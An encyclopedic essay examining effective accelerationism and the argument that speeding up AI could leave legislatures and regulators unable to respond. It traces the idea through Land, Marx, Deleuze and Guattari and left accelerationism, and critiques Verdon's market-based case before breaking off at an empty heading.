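# Effective accelerationism as a strategy: speeding up AI so that institutions cannot respond in time

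## What the argument claims and who makes it

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is a movement of technologists and investors who want AI to advance as fast as possible, with little regulation and with markets deciding how people use it. It began on Twitter in 2022 and is strongest in Silicon Valley. Its name combines those of two older movements. Effective altruism looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Accelerationism is a family of views that people should speed up existing technological and economic processes because of what those processes will do to the present order, or that people cannot slow them. E/acc is distinct from militant accelerationism, whose far-right adherents use terrorism to try to bring about social collapse.

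Some critics connect e/acc with the strategic argument that if AI progresses fast enough, institutions will be unable to respond in time, and that this is a good thing. Institutions here are the bodies and sets of rules that make binding decisions for a society, such as legislatures, courts, regulators and licensing systems. E/acc's founders do not make this argument in their founding text.

### The movement since 2022

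In May 2022 a Twitter user writing as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, announced "effective accelerationism" to his followers. He and three other pseudonymous writers, including Bayeslord, set out the idea in a newsletter the same month. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos admits that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", internet slang for a deliberately silly provocation.

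In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than a thousand people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. According to The New Atlantis, e/acc's supporters were dismayed that technologists themselves were asking for restraint. They began calling such people "decels", for decelerationists, or "doomers".

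The two camps disagree less about safety research than the insults suggest. Jezos and Bayeslord have both said repeatedly that they support alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering". They disagree with safety advocates about how large the danger is and who should manage it. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes Jezos putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at "zero or near zero".

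During 2023 the label spread among investors and founders. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates e/acc's arrival in the mainstream to around November, when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Weeks later Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Fortune (2023) noted that Verdon had also founded an AI hardware start-up called Extropic. By February 2025, accelerationists were at parties and conferences all over the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Marketplace (2025). Songyee Yoon, an investor it interviewed, pointed out that accelerationism comes in degrees, since most people in tech want AI to get better in some way.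 This makes it hard to say what "accelerationists" believe as a group.

Accelerationists' position had weakened by late 2026. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 was supposed to give the pro-technology right lasting influence in Washington. Fifteen months later, Leicht judged in *Failing the Future* that accelerationists were "losing ground" and had managed only a draw in domestic politics. In September 2026, the German journalist Brühl wrote in *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen* that the idea that AI endangers humanity's existence had become mainstream, and credited effective altruism with this change. The blogger Zvi, a critic of acceleration, reported in *AI #189* in October that opponents of this turn to caution were mainly attacking the people and groups behind AI safety, especially effective altruists.

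The vocabulary of the debate had also shifted to "pacing", which means choosing the speed of frontier AI development to fit what safeguards and institutions can handle. Zvi's *AI #197* records that by early December Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had published a second essay in favour of pacing, with a five-part outline for legislation. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) presented pacing as an accelerationist position, under the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Verdon told Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that he had started e/acc as a counterweight when every AI lab was "a doomer lab", and that it was now time for a synthesis of the two sides.

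### The four premises

Written out in full, the strategic argument has four premises:

1. AI capability grows faster than institutions respond to it.
2. Deliberate choices can widen that gap.
3. Institutions that fall far enough behind lose the power to restrict AI.
4. What follows is better, or safer, than what those institutions would have done.

Response lag, L, is the time between a new capability or harm appearing and a binding institutional response taking effect. Doubling time, D, is how long a measured AI capability takes to double. During the lag, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D).

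Suppose, for illustration, that a capability doubles every six months and a legislature needs two years to get from the first harm to a rule in force. The capability doubles four times in those two years, so the rule applies to systems sixteen times as capable as the ones that prompted it. If the doubling time falls to three months, the factor becomes 2^8, or 256. It is also 256 if the doubling time stays at six months but the lag grows to four years. Engineers and investors can therefore widen the gap by shortening the doubling time, and lobbyists can widen it by lengthening the lag. Only the engineers and investors are accelerating AI in the ordinary sense, which matters when critics accuse accelerationists of outrunning the law.

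A rule can still be useful even when the factor is large. A law that makes developers pay for whatever damage their systems cause applies at any level of capability, although a regulation that names a particular model size or ability may be obsolete on the day it takes effect. Test scores can also improve faster than a technology spreads into actual use (diffusion), and many of the harms that courts and regulators deal with arise only once people use the technology. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that institutions lag, but does not settle whether they lose control.

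The argument needs each of its premises. If institutions keep up, there is no gap to exploit. If nobody's choices can widen the gap, perhaps because the supply of chips and electricity sets the pace, the argument is only a prediction and gives no one a reason to act. Verdon told Manifold that people do not have the power to stop progress, yet in the same conversation he warned about the consequences of "killing AI in the womb". These remarks are consistent if he means that people can delay progress but not end it. A strategy of outrunning institutions depends on such differences in timing, since a few years either way may determine whether a law is passed in time.

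Institutions might instead fall behind but keep their power. A legislature that acts five years late can still enforce its laws through courts, police and tax collectors, and data centres are hard to hide. Speed would then give AI developers some years without rules, but the rules would still come and might be harsher because of the delay.

The last premise is a comparison, so defending it requires showing that the unregulated outcome is better than the regulated one by some measure. A low opinion of regulators is not enough. Verdon uses an unusual measure of a civilisation's progress, which is how much free energy (roughly, energy available to do work) it captures and how long it persists. He told Manifold that suffering is not an objective quantity from the standpoint of physics. People who care mainly about human welfare, or about citizens keeping a say in how they live, could accept every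 forecast in the argument and still reject its conclusion.

### Three versions that need different things

People who want speed to defeat institutions may have quite different outcomes in mind. Three versions are worth keeping apart.

In the evasion version, moving fast prevents regulation because the technology becomes too established to restrict. For example, a company might put its AI into so many businesses that, by the time a licensing law is ready, no legislator dares to switch it off.

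In the replacement version of the argument, rapid AI progress breaks existing institutions so that others can take their place. For example, AI-run clinics might outperform licensed hospitals by so much that patients permanently leave the old system and its regulators.

In the forced-reform version, a sudden shock pushes institutions into reforms that slow change would not bring. For example, if AI replaced most office workers within three years instead of thirty, a parliament would have to pass a guaranteed income that it would otherwise have put off forever.

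Evasion is the least demanding of these. It relies on existing institutions, because a company that wants to become too established to restrict needs courts to enforce its contracts and protect its property while it grows. Evasion requires only that lawmakers be unwilling to undo what has already been done. Replacement requires much more, because the old institutions have to fail and better ones have to be ready to take over. Forced reform requires the institutions to survive and react well. They must respond slowly to gradual change, then quickly and competently under the worst pressure they have ever faced. Anyone who hopes for this has to reject premise 3, since an institution that has lost its power over AI cannot deliver the reform.

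Versions of the argument differ so widely that a frightened public is a serious setback for someone who hopes to evade regulation but a sign of success for someone who hopes to shock governments into action. The New Atlantis reports that in March 2023 the musician Grimes warned e/acc's founders in an online discussion that they were "freaking people out" and leading non-profits to agitate for government regulation. Fortune quotes the columnist Ezra Klein making a similar point later that year, that contempt for society would turn people against the politics of growth.

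### Who actually holds the argument

Much of the confusion about e/acc comes from failing to separate a description, a forecast and a strategy. The description is that institutions are slow, which people on every side accept, including safety advocates who want a pause for that very reason. The forecast is that institutions will fail to cope. Nick Land, a philosopher whose writing shaped modern accelerationism, makes a forecast of this kind in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, where he predicts that "you'll be too slow to deal with it coherently". The strategy is to make institutions fail, and explicit statements of it are hard to find.

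In the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon, writing as beff, argues that markets adapt to new technology better than top-down control does, and that over-regulation slows progress. He never proposes there to speed up AI so that institutions cannot respond in time. His complaint about over-regulation fits poorly with that strategy, since regulators have to be effective to slow anything down. The closest he comes is a side note on "network states", the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's idea for new communities with their own forms of government. Verdon imagines an archipelago of them competing for members and capital until a few good models win out. He does hope for different institutions, but he expects them to win by attracting people, and the speed of AI plays no part in this.

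Verdon's 2026 interview with Manifold supports the same reading. He said he wanted AI to be used to improve policy and the running of organisations, AI capability to be spread widely enough that no company or country could dominate the rest, and AI labs to stay separate from the state. None of these aims requires governments to collapse. He once joked on Twitter that anyone who knew what Extropic was building would try to ban it, which hints at evasion but is weak evidence of a plan.

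Tan has rejected the radical reading. In a reply reproduced in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), he called himself a moderate Democrat and described e/acc as nonpartisan technological optimism. Xenogothic, a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, found this funny because it confirmed the scene's suspicion from the start that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism". These older accelerationists think the movement is too comfortable with the present order, which is hard to reconcile with a secret wish to break it.

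The claim that accelerationists intend to outpace institutions comes from their critics. Leicht gives the most detailed account, which is close to the evasion version. He says accelerationists in Washington have long asked mainly for government to leave AI alone, and he cites their early push for a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal replacement. He calls this a stalling game. But he is describing a lobby of companies, officials and political funders that is much broader than e/acc, and stalling delays the institutional response without speeding up AI. He also notes that OpenAI published a policy blueprint in 2026 proposing sweeping institutional changes to prepare society for rapid AI progress, though he suspects it may be a fig leaf. If it is sincere, at least one leading developer wants institutions that can keep up.

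Other accusations have weaker evidence behind them. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, an article on Techdirt, charges the movement with subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative that it presents as inevitable. This accuses the movement of indifference to what people want, but someone can be indifferent to whether institutions keep up without trying to defeat them. *The Acceleration Paradox*, a self-published work, contrasts a fast "clock of capability" with a slow "clock of control" that runs at the pace of committees and courts, and claims that e/acc would "smash" the slow one. That claim matches the replacement version of the argument, but "smash" is a critic's metaphor and poor evidence of what e/acc's members intend.

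Anonymous commenters on internet forums state the argument most plainly. One self-described accelerationist, who had dropped out of medical school, gave the replacement version. The commenter argued that regulation only ever tightens, because the case for a new rule always sounds more convincing than the case for relaxing an old one. The commenter thought AI research was the exception, since rival countries are racing and results are easy to reproduce, and hoped for AI powerful enough to make it possible to "fire everyone" and open a hospital whose medicine worked.

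Another commenter, discussing e/acc, argued that rapid job loss would force reform. If AI takes a few more jobs each year, the commenter said, too few people will protest in any one year, and the rich will end up owning everyone else. But if nearly all jobs vanish within a few years, nationalising assets becomes hard to argue against, and "fully automated communism" can follow. Verdon, who wants free markets, would presumably object strongly. The commenter had compared gradual job loss to slowly boiling a frog. Someone replied that the proverb is backwards, because a frog jumps out of slowly heating water but dies before it can escape boiling water.

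## The view that speed leaves no time to decide

The belief that speed by itself can defeat institutions is older than e/acc. Its best-known modern form comes from a short 2017 essay by Nick Land, and e/acc later borrowed parts of his account. In the 1990s Land worked at the University of Warwick with a group that mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk fiction and dance music. His prose still reflects those influences, but his argument is fairly simple.

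### Land's argument step by step

Parliaments, like people, need time to deliberate. Land thinks the time available is shrinking, while people assume they will always have time to think because they always have had it. A public conversation about acceleration therefore probably starts "just in time to be too late".

To explain why the time to decide shrinks, he borrows from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Negative feedback corrects deviations. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees closes half of the remaining gap every hour, a room that starts at 28 degrees will be at 24 after one hour, 22 after two and 21 after three. Positive feedback makes deviations larger. Suppose a town sells cloth and spends the profits on looms, which make more cloth to sell. If each round raises output by half, output goes from 100 to 150, then 225, then about 338, and nothing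 inside the loop brings it back down.

Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry keep stimulating each other, with mankind as its "temporary host". He associates institutions with negative feedback, the kind a thermostat uses, mostly by implication, through a pun on the fixed "state" in which such feedback keeps a system.

When the two loops interact, the thermostat can fall behind. Suppose an inspector in the cloth town orders smoke controls to match the last count of output, which was 150. The mills are already producing 225, so the controls are a third too weak.

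Land's conclusion is "terminal institutional paralysis". He writes that doing anything would now take too long, so "events increasingly just happen". On his account, acceleration consists of rushing people past the point where they can respond, so better management could not cure the paralysis. When people finally say they have to do something, the accelerationist asks why they are only saying so now.

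AI gives Land a better example than he had in 2017. Basic Income Earth Network's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026) makes a similar point without the philosophy. If AI helps to build better AI, the pace of change depends less on "human institutional speed" and more on inputs such as computing power, capital, data and energy. But governments already tax, license or restrict all of these inputs, so people outside the loop can influence it through them. Land's account leaves this out.

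### From Marx to Deleuze and Guattari

Land traces his thinking back to a speech on free trade that Karl Marx gave to the Democratic Association in Brussels on 9 January 1848. Britain had just repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, and manufacturers were promising workers cheap bread.

Marx, in *On the Question of Free Trade*, told his audience that manufacturers wanted cheap bread so that they could pay lower wages. To show what industrial progress did to workers, he said that the number of cotton spinners in 36 Manchester factories fell from 1,088 in 1829 to 448 in 1841, and that those 448 tended 53,353 more spindles than the larger workforce had. He said free trade meant the freedom of capital "to crush the worker", but he supported it anyway. He argued that tariffs preserve the existing order, while free trade breaks up old nationalities, drives the conflict between workers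 and owners to its extreme and so "hastens the social revolution".

Marx argued that workers can blame tariffs for their poverty as long as tariffs exist, but will see that capital itself is the cause once the tariffs have gone. His version of acceleration therefore needs people to have time to understand what is happening to them and to organise, while Land's needs them not to have that time. Britain went on to trade freely for decades without a revolution, which counts against the oldest forecast in the tradition.

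In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and psychoanalyst Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further into it and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. They used "deterritorialization" for the way markets loosen people and things from their fixed places, as when a villager leaves the family's land for a factory wage. Capitalism then ties people down again in new ways. Accelerating the process would mean pushing the loosening beyond the point where capitalism could contain it.

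Readers disagree about how Deleuze and Guattari expected this to end. Noys (2014) says in *Malign Velocities* that they aimed for capitalism's "meltdown". In a passage reproduced on the website Neon Vagabond, the philosopher Pete Wolfendale cites their remark that "nothing has ever died of contradictions" as proof that they did not expect such a collapse. Williams (2013) adds in *Escape Velocities* that they ultimately advised accelerating with care, to avoid total destruction, and that Land dropped this caution.

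Land also gave up revolution as a goal. He sees no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it, because he thinks capitalism already overturns itself more thoroughly than any revolutionary could. He does not require anything better to follow. His essay is therefore an awkward basis for a strategy, since a strategist needs some outcome to aim at.

### Left accelerationism wants institutions that can plan

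Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek tried to reclaim the idea for the left in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published by Critical Legal Thinking. They agreed with Land that institutions were slow, writing that crises were gathering speed while "politics withers and retreats". But they accused him of confusing speed with acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast within limits that never change, whereas real acceleration would also involve steering towards something new.

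They wanted to repurpose capitalism's infrastructure for common ends, and said it was not "to be smashed". They argued that technology would never be enough without political action. They called for economic planning and took as a model Project Cybersyn, Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to help manage its economy through a network of telex machines linked to a central computer. They also wanted new think tanks, media under popular control and a legitimate central authority that citizens would control collectively.

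All this requires more capacity to decide, so left accelerationism does not support the idea of outrunning institutions. Lu Zhoulai, a Chinese professor, nevertheless attributes something like that idea to it in *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点* ("AI acceleration may become capitalism's perfect detonation point"), which describes the manifesto as a plan to widen capitalism's contradictions until they reach a breaking point (Lu, 2026). That description is much closer to what Marx wrote in 1848 than to what Williams and Srnicek wrote.

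Land objected that the left accelerationists had artificially separated technology from capitalism. He claimed that anything that keeps acceleration going will turn out to be capital. This is close to a definition, and it would make a fast-growing planned economy "capital" as well. The Italian theorist Franco "Bifo" Berardi criticised them from the opposing side, arguing, as *Critique of Accelerationism* summarises his view, that acceleration in itself only adds to the power of capital. Left accelerationism did not last long enough to test either claim. Land thought that it had already dissolved into ordinary socialist politics by 2017, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, found few left accelerationists remaining.

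### Would sudden job loss force redistribution?

Supporters of the forced-reform version share Marx's hope that a crisis will bring change, but they expect existing governments to deliver it. Their central claim is that the speed of job losses matters as well as their number.

A simple model shows how the same job losses could lead to reform if they came quickly but not if they came slowly. Suppose AI eventually takes the jobs of 30 percent of workers. Each of them protests for three years, then finds other work, retires or gives up. Parliament acts once 15 percent of workers are protesting at the same time. If the losses are spread evenly over thirty years, 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each year, and no more than 3 percent protest at once. If they are spread evenly over three years, the share protesting reaches 15 percent halfway through the second year, and parliament acts.

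The result depends heavily on the assumption that people stop protesting. If they never find comparable work and never give up, the slow path would also lead to reform, but late, when it reaches 15 percent in the fifteenth year.

Anonymous forum commenters draw the contrast between sudden and gradual job loss most sharply, while named writers have made the simpler claim that large job losses would force governments to act. Kevin Drum, in Mother Jones' *Mass Unemployment Will Start Around 2025* (2017), predicted that the rich would have to be "dragged kicking and screaming" into large-scale redistribution once AI began to change society. Darrow (2017), in *Automation, Robots, and Job Losses Could Make Universal Income a Reality*, reported that some academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought job losses could force Washington to guarantee everyone an income, though only after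 years or even decades. Neither article argues for speeding up AI to make this happen sooner, and the academics' timescale suggests that slow change might be enough.

Governments can improvise under pressure, as they did with emergency spending during COVID. Covi Franklin, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether they have decided to leave AI job losses to a similar rapid response. If so, the forced-reform argument describes what governments already plan to do. But Franklin is only asking, and has no evidence that any government has decided this.

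The shock would be hard to produce deliberately. AI research can move quickly while jobs disappear slowly, because each employer decides separately how to use the technology. According to the Basic Income Earth Network article, the first losses will look like a manager asking why a team of ten cannot become a team of six, or a company that stops hiring beginners, who then have no lay-off to protest against. Faster AI progress might just mean more losses of this kind.

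Existing programmes could also absorb the pressure. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that all fifty US states already have unemployment insurance, whereas a universal basic income would need new infrastructure and contentious decisions about who qualifies. Unemployment insurance is a thermostat in Land's sense, since payments rise with job losses and no legislature has to meet first. By helping people through a sudden shock, it would weaken the demand for the radical reform that the shock was supposed to bring.

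Critics on the left also worry that the reform would be the wrong one. LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* objects that talk of basic income presents automation as inevitable, when it results from social and political choices, and reduces workers to asking the winners for a share. Lu calls basic income a pseudo-socialist scheme in which technology companies keep the productive assets and everyone else gets a subsidy. Waiting until most workers have lost their jobs would make this worse, because they can bargain by threatening to strike only while employers still need them.

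### Advice that nobody can take

Forced reform assumes that somebody can choose how fast AI arrives. Unconditional accelerationists, a small online group that Land praised in his essay, deny this. Vincent Garton, one of them, named their position "antipraxis", from praxis, which means putting theory into action. In passages reproduced on Neon Vagabond, he argues that the world "will route around our decisions". His answers to the question of what is to be done are "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go".

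Members of the group say this is different from doing nothing. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) accepts that unconditional accelerationism rejects praxis in the left's usual sense but denies that it rejects action more broadly. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020) objects that people keep confusing antipraxis with Land's advice to "Do nothing", and prefers Deleuze's call to "make yourself worthy of the process". The primer on Neon Vagabond compares demanding a practice from accelerationism to demanding one from the theory of gravity.

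If Garton is right, campaigning for acceleration makes as little sense as campaigning for gravity. An engineer who works nights to speed up AI and a senator who drafts a bill to slow it down would both have roughly no influence on the overall course of events, so nobody could usefully follow advice to accelerate. The strategy would make sense if people had some influence over timing, but regulators would then have that influence too.

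Land's essay has the same problem. Land writes that "the only way forward is through", which sounds like a recommendation, but by the essay's account no one could follow it.

### "The worse, the better"

Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, introduced the term "accelerationism" to criticize a tendency he opposed. In a passage that Williams quotes, he describes it as an exotic form of *la politique du pire*, the politics of making things worse. Its adherents believe that capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, and conclude that they should make capitalism more extreme, on the principle of "the worse the better".

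In *Malign Velocities*, Noys calls this a "defeatist strategy" and connects it with the failed hopes of the French uprising of May 1968. Once radicals stop believing that anyone outside capitalism can overthrow it, going along with it and speeding it up may look like the only opposition left. The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard took this furthest in 1974, when he claimed that English workers had enjoyed the exhaustion of working in the mines and factories, and he lost most of his friends on the left as a result.

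Noys's best objection is the practical one that radicals who immerse themselves in capitalism this completely can no longer distinguish their own strategy from capitalism itself. A person who wants deregulation to wreck the system and a person who wants it to get rich will support the same bills, and the second has more money to spend on getting them passed.

Mark Fisher, a cultural theorist who had belonged to Land's group at Warwick, rejected this account of accelerationism. For him, it meant speeding up only the processes that break down fixed social ranks, which capitalism starts and then obstructs. Xenogothic quotes him as saying that it never meant speeding up everything in capitalism "willy-nilly, in the hope that capitalism will thereby collapse". Fisher saw capitalism as a failed escape from feudalism, because it had abolished the old castes but rebuilt them as classes. Wolfendale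 says that nobody in the main anthology of accelerationist writing wants collapse, not even Land, who likes capitalism.

Fisher's defence works for his own position and for the 2013 manifesto. It works less well for Marx, who defended free trade in his speech because it would push a conflict to breaking point, although he wanted a workers' revolution, not general ruin. Fisher avoids Noys's charge by giving up the claim that speed is good in itself. But if only some processes should go faster, somebody has to choose them and hold the others back, and that is work for institutions.

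### From slow to paralysed

Slow institutions can still keep their power. To support his claim that they are heading for paralysis, Land would also have to show that circumstances change so much during each deliberation that the resulting decision is useless, and that institutions cannot avoid this by deciding faster or in advance.

Land shows neither. His essay compares modernity to a hydrogen bomb, quotes Marx and Deleuze and Guattari, and lists technologies he expects to flood in, including blockchains, drone logistics and virtual reality. It names no legislature, court or regulator that tried to respond to one of these technologies and failed, and it doesn't measure how long decisions used to take or take now. His claim is also hard to test. Because he makes paralysis part of what acceleration is, he can treat any institution that acts in time as a sign that acceleration has not gone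 far enough yet.

The feedback analogy does not establish his conclusion either. A thermostat can control a runaway process with strong corrections as well as quick ones. If it cuts the power to the boiler, it works even with an old reading, because the correction does not depend on the room's exact temperature. A ban or a compulsory shutdown is a correction of this kind. It may be crude and do a lot of damage, but it is not necessarily too weak just because it comes late.

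Marx's speech contains a better historical case than anything in Land's essay, and it supports the opposite conclusion. English workers had spent thirty years asking for a ten-hour limit on the working day without success. Then the manufacturers got the Corn Laws repealed, and the landlords took revenge by helping the workers pass the Ten Hours Bill. Parliament had been extremely slow, but it was still able to regulate the most dynamic industry of its time. It acted because two powerful groups had fallen out, which had little to do with how fast the industry was moving.

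Lu offers a more concrete version of the argument that time is running out. Railways and electricity took decades to get from invention to finished infrastructure, he says, which gave societies time to fight over new rules and adjust. With AI, a few companies on the American west coast gained control of the models, data and computing power within several years, leaving almost no room for adjustment. Historians could at least check this comparison. But Lu also argues that China, which fits technology into national planning, has more tools for managing the risks. If he is right, speed alone does not cause paralysis, which also depends on how a country organises its institutions.

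## The e/acc case that markets adapt better than governments

Land thinks institutions will fail when change is fast because they will run out of time to respond. E/acc's founders argue instead that anyone who tries to direct a complex society from the top will choose badly, however long they get to think. They would leave most decisions about AI to markets, where many people try different things and the failures go out of business. Their argument is about who should respond to AI, so it would still apply if AI were advancing slowly.

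### Why the founders distrust central control

In notes he published in 2022 under the name beff, Verdon describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. He considers capitalism a form of intelligence because it keeps moving resources to the meta-organisms that prove useful, without anyone needing to understand the whole system.

A regulator does need to understand society, and Verdon argues that no regulator can. He says officials rely on very simple, "low-order" models. A first-order model is a straight line, such as a rule that assumes an AI system with twice the computing power is twice as dangerous. He says society is chaotic, which in mathematics means that small errors about the present grow exponentially. If an error doubles every month, an official who is 1 percent wrong in January about how companies use AI will be 64 percent wrong by July. Verdon thinks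 even total surveillance would not help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to something humans can put into words.

He gave a longer version in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He asked listeners to imagine a company where 10,000 people report directly to the chief executive. Even an AI in that job, he said, would struggle to absorb so much information. Real companies have layers instead. Programmers revise their code during the day, their manager checks on perhaps five of them each week, and more senior managers oversee more of the company but check on it less often.

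Verdon accepts hierarchy but objects to detailed control from the top. He told Manifold in 2026 that few bits of information can reach the top, so few bits of control should come back down. His example was the Federal Reserve, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. The Fed is a surprising model for a critic of central control, since it is among the most powerful central institutions. But the example suggests he might eventually accept AI regulation that consisted of one coarse setting and no detailed rulebook.

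Verdon argues that markets don't need a good forecast because they search. He compares them to many walkers spread over a landscape, each looking for higher ground. Computer scientists distinguish exploitation, using the best option found so far, from exploration, trying others. People who always eat at their favourite restaurant are exploiting, and will never discover a better one. Verdon thinks safety advocates would make a whole civilisation behave this way.

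He also thinks governments learn slowly because a badly run government can last for decades, whereas a badly run company goes bankrupt. He told Manifold that applying the same pressure to countries would be "devastating for people in that country". Someone who hoped AI would break governments, as in the replacement version of the strategic argument, would be unlikely to raise that concern.

Verdon's argument from chaos is too weak to support his conclusion. Builders in Montreal can't forecast the weather for a particular day next year, but they insulate houses because they know January will be colder than July. Governments can write some rules with only this kind of general knowledge. Chaos also makes optimistic forecasts as unreliable as pessimistic ones. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that society is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, yet he also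 said physics shows that the future will be "better and grander statistically".

Verdon's case for searching is better, because competing companies seldom all make the same mistake at once. It works as long as one company's mistake does not ruin the others. Hsu told him that safety advocates would accept as much variety as possible if they could remove the catastrophic outcomes. Verdon answered that nobody can do that without also losing disruptive inventions, which come from the extremes too. He is right about some rules. But drug trials stop many harmful medicines and still let through very good ones after a delay, so people have to judge how much of the upside they would lose under each rule.

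### Capture and the spread of AI power

The founders also worry about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the regulation that is supposed to restrain them. Large companies may even welcome strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Suppose a licence to train AI models costs $5 million a year in lawyers and paperwork. A company with revenue of $5 billion would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half its revenue on the licence and probably close.

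Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the big AI companies were using fear of AI to get rules of this kind, and that they and the government could end up as an "AI cartel" with absolute power over everyone else. He also objected to the idea of requiring people to register their GPUs, the chips that run most AI, with the government. He said the extra trouble would put off amateurs, some of whom might otherwise have made important discoveries, including about safety.

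Verdon drew a second argument from his background in quantum computing. Quantum computers are so fragile that engineers spread each piece of information over many parts to keep damage to one part from destroying it. He wants power over AI to have the same fault tolerance, because if a few people control everything, an enemy needs to corrupt only those few. One of e/acc's founders made the point more bluntly in a conversation with Andreessen in March 2023, objecting to people who would destroy the "techno-capital machine" and "give the keys to a few hall monitors", according to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

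Verdon's main example of such fragility is OpenAI in November 2023, when a couple of board members had enough power to bring the organisation close to collapse. Those board members were not government officials, so the example shows that private companies can concentrate power dangerously too. By the same reasoning, a competition authority that broke up a dominant AI company would serve one of e/acc's aims.

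To spread AI power, Verdon wants open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to stay close behind the best commercial ones. By December 2024 he was also discussing a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the US constitutional right to own guns, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He told Manifold that a similar right to own computing power for AI would stop governments from keeping it to themselves, and that the First Amendment's protection of speech should also cover "synthetic speech". But a constitutional right needs legislatures to adopt it, through one of the slowest processes in American government, and courts to enforce it against the government. A movement that wanted these institutions powerless would have little use for such a right.

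The worry about capture is reasonable, but companies can also capture a government to keep it from acting, which is roughly what Leicht accuses accelerationist lobbyists of attempting. And a licensing law can exempt small developers, which removes most of the start-up's problem.

Verdon's answer to proposals for a pause has similar gaps. Hsu reasoned that any country left out of a pause, such as Singapore, would keep building, so controlling AI would require power over the whole planet. Verdon agreed, and described a world government that uses its single AI to manufacture consent until democracy is an illusion. That may be a fair objection to a permanent worldwide ban, but it doesn't apply to a national law that makes companies test their systems or pay for damage.

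When asked whether he would want China to pause if the United States did, he replied that both countries would secretly carry on, without saying which outcome he preferred. He said he could imagine some regulation, but that having none was best for now, "until we figure out" how the technology works. He offered no test for when that point is reached, and it might never be if society is as impossible to model as the 2022 notes claim.

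### Andreessen's list of enemies

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, reached more people than Verdon's notes and is much more hostile to existing institutions. Fortune (2023) called it a defence of libertarian capitalism and a tirade against "collectivism, institutions, and risk management". Its closing list of enemies, as excerpted in the forum post *Marc Andreessen*, includes statism, central planning, bureaucracy, "vetocracy" (where too many people can block a decision) and gerontocracy (rule by the old).

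404 Media also quotes Andreessen blaming sixty years of demoralisation on ideas such as the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but that distinction is hard to maintain because he also calls impeding AI "a form of murder".

Andreessen complains that institutions obstruct growth. He wants people to defeat the ideas behind these institutions by argument, and does not suggest that AI should advance too fast for the institutions to react. According to another article in Fortune (2023), he also credits technology with protecting America's liberal democracy, and mentions regulation only once, when he lists regulatory capture beside monopolies and cartels. As an investor in technology companies, he has an obvious interest in weak regulators. But that list shows that he also opposes monopolies, and e/acc's writings do not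 explain how markets would get rid of them on their own.

### What Fisher's theorem says

The 2022 notes give a mathematical argument for variety, based on the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" of the British statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. In Verdon's summary, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. He concludes that a society must maintain variance to stay adaptable, and that regulation does harm by suppressing variance.

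Fitness here means how fast something multiplies. Suppose a dish holds equal numbers of two strains of bacteria, one growing at a rate of 1 per day and the other at 3. The average rate is 2 and the variance is 1. The faster strain makes up a growing share of the dish, so the average rises, at first by 1 per day. If the two rates were 1.5 and 2.5, the average would still be 2, but the variance would be 0.25 and the average would rise only a quarter as fast. If both strains grew at the same rate, selection could not raise the average.

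Fisher's result is narrower than Verdon's summary of it. In a *fixed* environment, natural selection increases mean fitness at a rate equal to the *additive genetic* variance in fitness.

Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on. It excludes differences that nobody inherits, and markets have plenty of these. For example, a company may double its sales because a rival's factory burned down, and competitors who copy its methods will gain nothing from them.

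The assumption of a fixed environment is a bigger problem for e/acc, because a new technology changes the conditions everyone else has to adapt to. Biologists have extended Fisher's result to cover such changes, as in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*. When the environment changes, average fitness may fall even while selection works exactly as Fisher described.

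### When the target keeps moving

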